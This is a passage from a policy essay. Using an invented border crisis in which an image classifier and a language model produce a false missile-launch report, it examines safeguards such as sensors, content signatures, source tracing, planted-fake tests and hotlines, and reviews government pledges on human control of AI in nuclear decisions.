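The invented border crisis can show what each safeguard would do. In this version, the six vehicles are fuel trucks, but an image classifier labels them as mobile launchers. An hour later, an anonymous account posts a forged video of a missile rising to its firing position in a forest. A language model combines the label and the video and writes, in the standard format for intelligence, "Six launchers have deployed and are preparing to fire. Imagery and video confirm." The report reaches the leader with advice to disperse the bombers.

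### Sensors and signatures

An independent sensor could have caught the error when the vehicles were labelled. Radar responds to shape and metal rather than colour, so a radar image might have shown fuel tanks where the classifier had inferred missiles. Radio traffic from a supply unit would have supported the same conclusion. Such checks work well when the sensors fail for different reasons, as the two-alarm calculation showed. But a good decoy can fool both camera and radar, and if the vehicles had been real launchers, neither sensor could have shown why they had moved.

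Authentication would apply to the video. A camera with this feature calculates a short code, or hash, from the image and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if even one pixel has changed. Camera makers and software companies already use a common format, Content Credentials, for such signatures.

The forged video would have had no valid signature from a trusted camera, but most genuine videos from a war don't have one either. If 5% of genuine clips and no fakes had a signature, a missing signature would only slightly lower the odds that a clip was genuine (the likelihood ratio is 0.95). An agency that rejected every unsigned clip would then discard 95% of the genuine ones.

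Signatures would be more useful on a government's own messages. An adversary's officials would find it harder to dismiss a leader's nuclear warning as a deepfake if the recording were signed. Europe's Galileo satellites now provide a similar check for navigation signals. A signature proves only who signed a file and that nobody has altered it since, so Russia's miscaptioned "dirty bomb" photograph could have passed this test.

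### Sources, labels and dissent

If every claim in the ship report had been traced to its source, readers would have seen that the weakest one, "preparing to fire", rested on one post by an unknown account. American intelligence rules already require analysts to describe their sources and how reliable they are. It is not public whether the ship report complied with those rules.

Software can make references to source documents easier to add but also less trustworthy, since a language model may cite a real document for a claim it does not support. The program that retrieves the documents should therefore create the links, and a person should read the documents cited for any claim that could lead to military action. If an agency later withdraws a report, analysts can also use the links to find every judgement that relied on it. They would still have to recognise for themselves when a rival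 has dispersed its forces in reaction to their own country's bombers.

A label saying that AI wrote the report would have removed some of the authority its standard format gave it. The label would lose its effect if most reports had one, which could happen soon. Some labels may even create unearned trust, as the words "extensively tested" did among the West Point cadets. It would be more useful to mark the sentences a model inferred and name the person who checked them against the evidence.

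An analyst assigned to argue the opposite would have asked what else could be under the netting. Israel set up a unit to challenge prevailing assessments after it failed to foresee the Egyptian and Syrian attack of 1973, but the Hamas attack of October 2023 still surprised the country. In experiments by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth, people who played the part of a dissenter did less to stimulate original thinking than people who really disagreed. The KGB officers in London who thought Moscow was wrong about RYaN might have been more valuable than an appointed critic if headquarters had asked for their doubts along with their reports.

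### Tests and reviews before a crisis

Airports already test their screeners by using software to add images of guns and bombs to some X-ray pictures. The tests keep screeners alert, since they almost never see a real weapon, and show managers how many of the fake images they miss. An intelligence agency could plant forged videos in the same way and track how far each one gets. Earlier tests might have shown that finished reports regularly used anonymous clips as confirmation.

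For nuclear warning, the tests would have to run on a separate copy of the system to avoid another alarm like that of 1979. They should also include true but surprising reports, or analysts will learn to reject everything alarming. A team that caught all of 60 planted fakes could still be missing about one in 20, so a perfect result would not prove that the team was safe.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* defines fail-safe reviews as comprehensive, independent and periodic reviews that aim to make nuclear and related systems as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The United States held one in the early 1990s under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, and Congress ordered another in the defence act for 2022. Such a review could have found, years before the border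 crisis, that no officer was responsible for looking at the original photograph.

According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, AI undermines assumptions that guided earlier reviews, including that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. Reviewers would also need an unusual mix of knowledge, because the people who build advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear officials do not understand the models. A review limited to the nuclear command system would miss most of the steps in the example, because those steps took place in ordinary intelligence work.

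### More time, and a call to the other capital

Other safeguards need a longer decision time, although extra time alone would not have caught any error in the report. A radar satellite may take hours to pass overhead, and a team with a queue of videos may take just as long to reach the forged one. News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) recounts that India has sponsored a UN resolution since 1998 calling for nuclear forces to come off high alert. Critics reply that states would rush to restore the alert in a crisis, and each would then see the other preparing its weapons. That is a serious problem for a state with vulnerable forces. Keeping warheads apart from missiles creates the same risk, but it also gives officials hours to find a mistake.

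A hotline would have let the leader ask the adversary about the vehicles. The adversary could have answered that they were fuel trucks and perhaps pulled back the netting so the next satellite could see them, as Soviet crews uncovered missiles on ships in 1962. According to Pompeo, American diplomats carried this kind of message between India and Pakistan in 2019.

Channels between governments have often failed for ordinary reasons. Norway told Russia about its research rocket before launching it in 1995, but the notice did not reach the radar crews. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. India and Pakistan agreed in 2005 to announce ballistic missile tests in advance, but the agreement does not cover cruise missiles like the one India fired by accident in 2022.

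### What governments have promised

Most official commitments are about who decides to launch, so the leader in the example could keep nearly all of them and still act on the false report.

For the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use. This is the most relevant pledge for intelligence because it covers informing those decisions, while the Biden–Xi statement of November 2024 covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. However, the three governments did not define which actions are critical or what a person must do to be in control. The next review conference ended in May 2026 without consensus, according to Jiji Press's *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026).

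In the American defence act for 2025, Congress made it policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human actions to carry out a president's nuclear decision. The policy also protects the validation of messages from commanders, which could help against a forged order but not a forged report. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to preserve human judgement and accountability in the military's use of AI and to protect human skills, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. Protecting skills matters for intelligence because a reviewer who no longer knows how to read a satellite image cannot correct the software. Congress had not passed either bill by late November.

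The UN General Assembly first addressed AI in nuclear command in December 2025. In resolution 80/23, it demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against it: France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025). Three of these six had made a similar promise in 2022, so a vote against the resolution did not necessarily mean opposition to human control.

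The United States has hardened its position on military AI in general. In 2024, only North Korea and Russia voted in committee against a draft resolution encouraging states to address the technology's risks, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. In 2025, the United States joined them in voting against a follow-up. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the US delegation feared a "global governance regime" that would centralize control of the technology.

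At the first review conference of the treaty that bans nuclear weapons, 75 states warned about AI in nuclear command and called for full human control. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, according to ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026). India had told a UN committee in October 2026 that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but it did not apply this principle to the intelligence behind that decision.

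### The US–China agreement and the incident channel

On 25 September 2026 the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" with China for AI incidents and a separate dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, as Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported. The announcement did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the channel as one the two countries were still establishing and said it would let either side promptly warn the other of serious incidents, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

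Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the channel to deal mainly with AI agents that break into computer systems and with accidental cyberattacks. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution adds that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy consultant, says each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

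A false intelligence report may not meet any such threshold. If the United States had used the channel during the ship episode, it would have had to admit the chatbot's mistake and might have revealed what it had intercepted. An agreement could make the channel easier to use by letting a government say it had withdrawn a report and was standing down, without explaining how it got the information.

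Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that both agreed "no major military operation" should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The agreement goes beyond nuclear weapons, but VOA notes that neither government put it in a written statement. The Chinese account was vaguer. The state news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

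The same day, the two presidents and Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no date, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported. Xi also proposed a crisis-communication mechanism for the three powers, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. A three-way channel could help if a forger tried to make one power blame another, but so far it is only a proposal.

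| Commitment | Decision to launch | Intelligence behind it | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, UK and US, 2022 | Covered | Covered in principle by "informing" | Political pledge |
| Biden–Xi, 2024 | Covered | Not covered | Political statement |
| US defence act for 2025 | Covered | Not covered, apart from the validation of commanders' messages | Policy statement in law |
| UN resolution 80/23, 2025 | Covered through command systems | Perhaps warning systems, but not wider intelligence | Not binding |
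| Trump–Xi, November 2026 | Covered as a major military action | Not covered | No written text |
| US–China incident channel | Not covered | Possible, if the two sides agree to report such errors | Terms unpublished |

### Secrecy, delay and deference

Governments cannot easily verify each other's promises about software. A government can count a rival's missile silos by satellite, but it cannot see which program the rival uses to sort intelligence. If a state let a rival inspect its warning software, it would reveal how to deceive that software, and it could install a different version after the inspectors left. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (Observer Research Foundation, 2026) also describes rivalry and uneven commitments as limits on what the UN resolution can achieve.

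Secrecy is a stronger objection to the pledges than to the safeguards. A government that traces its sources and tests its analysts is less likely to act on a false report, even if its rival doesn't know about these measures, and it can start without a treaty. But it cannot reassure its rival by acting alone, and the rival may still fear a launch based on a machine's mistake.

The time these checks take is a harder problem. For the report about the six vehicles, getting a new radar image, checking the video's origin and hearing a dissenting opinion might take several hours. A leader in a border crisis could usually wait that long before dispersing bombers, but one who has just heard that missiles are in flight would have to rely on checks that engineers had already built into the sensors. Careful checking also makes it easier for an adversary to create a backlog with fakes. Agencies could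 limit the delays by checking most thoroughly the claims that would lead to a military move, even if other claims were more alarming.

Human review also fails if reviewers defer to the machine. Liao warns that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on its recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions must stay with people. If software and an officer each catch 80% of false reports and err independently, 4% get through. If the officer instead accepts the software's result without checking half the time, 12% get through. Officers could keep the two checks separate by recording their own judgement before seeing the software's result, but this would use up some of the time the software saves.
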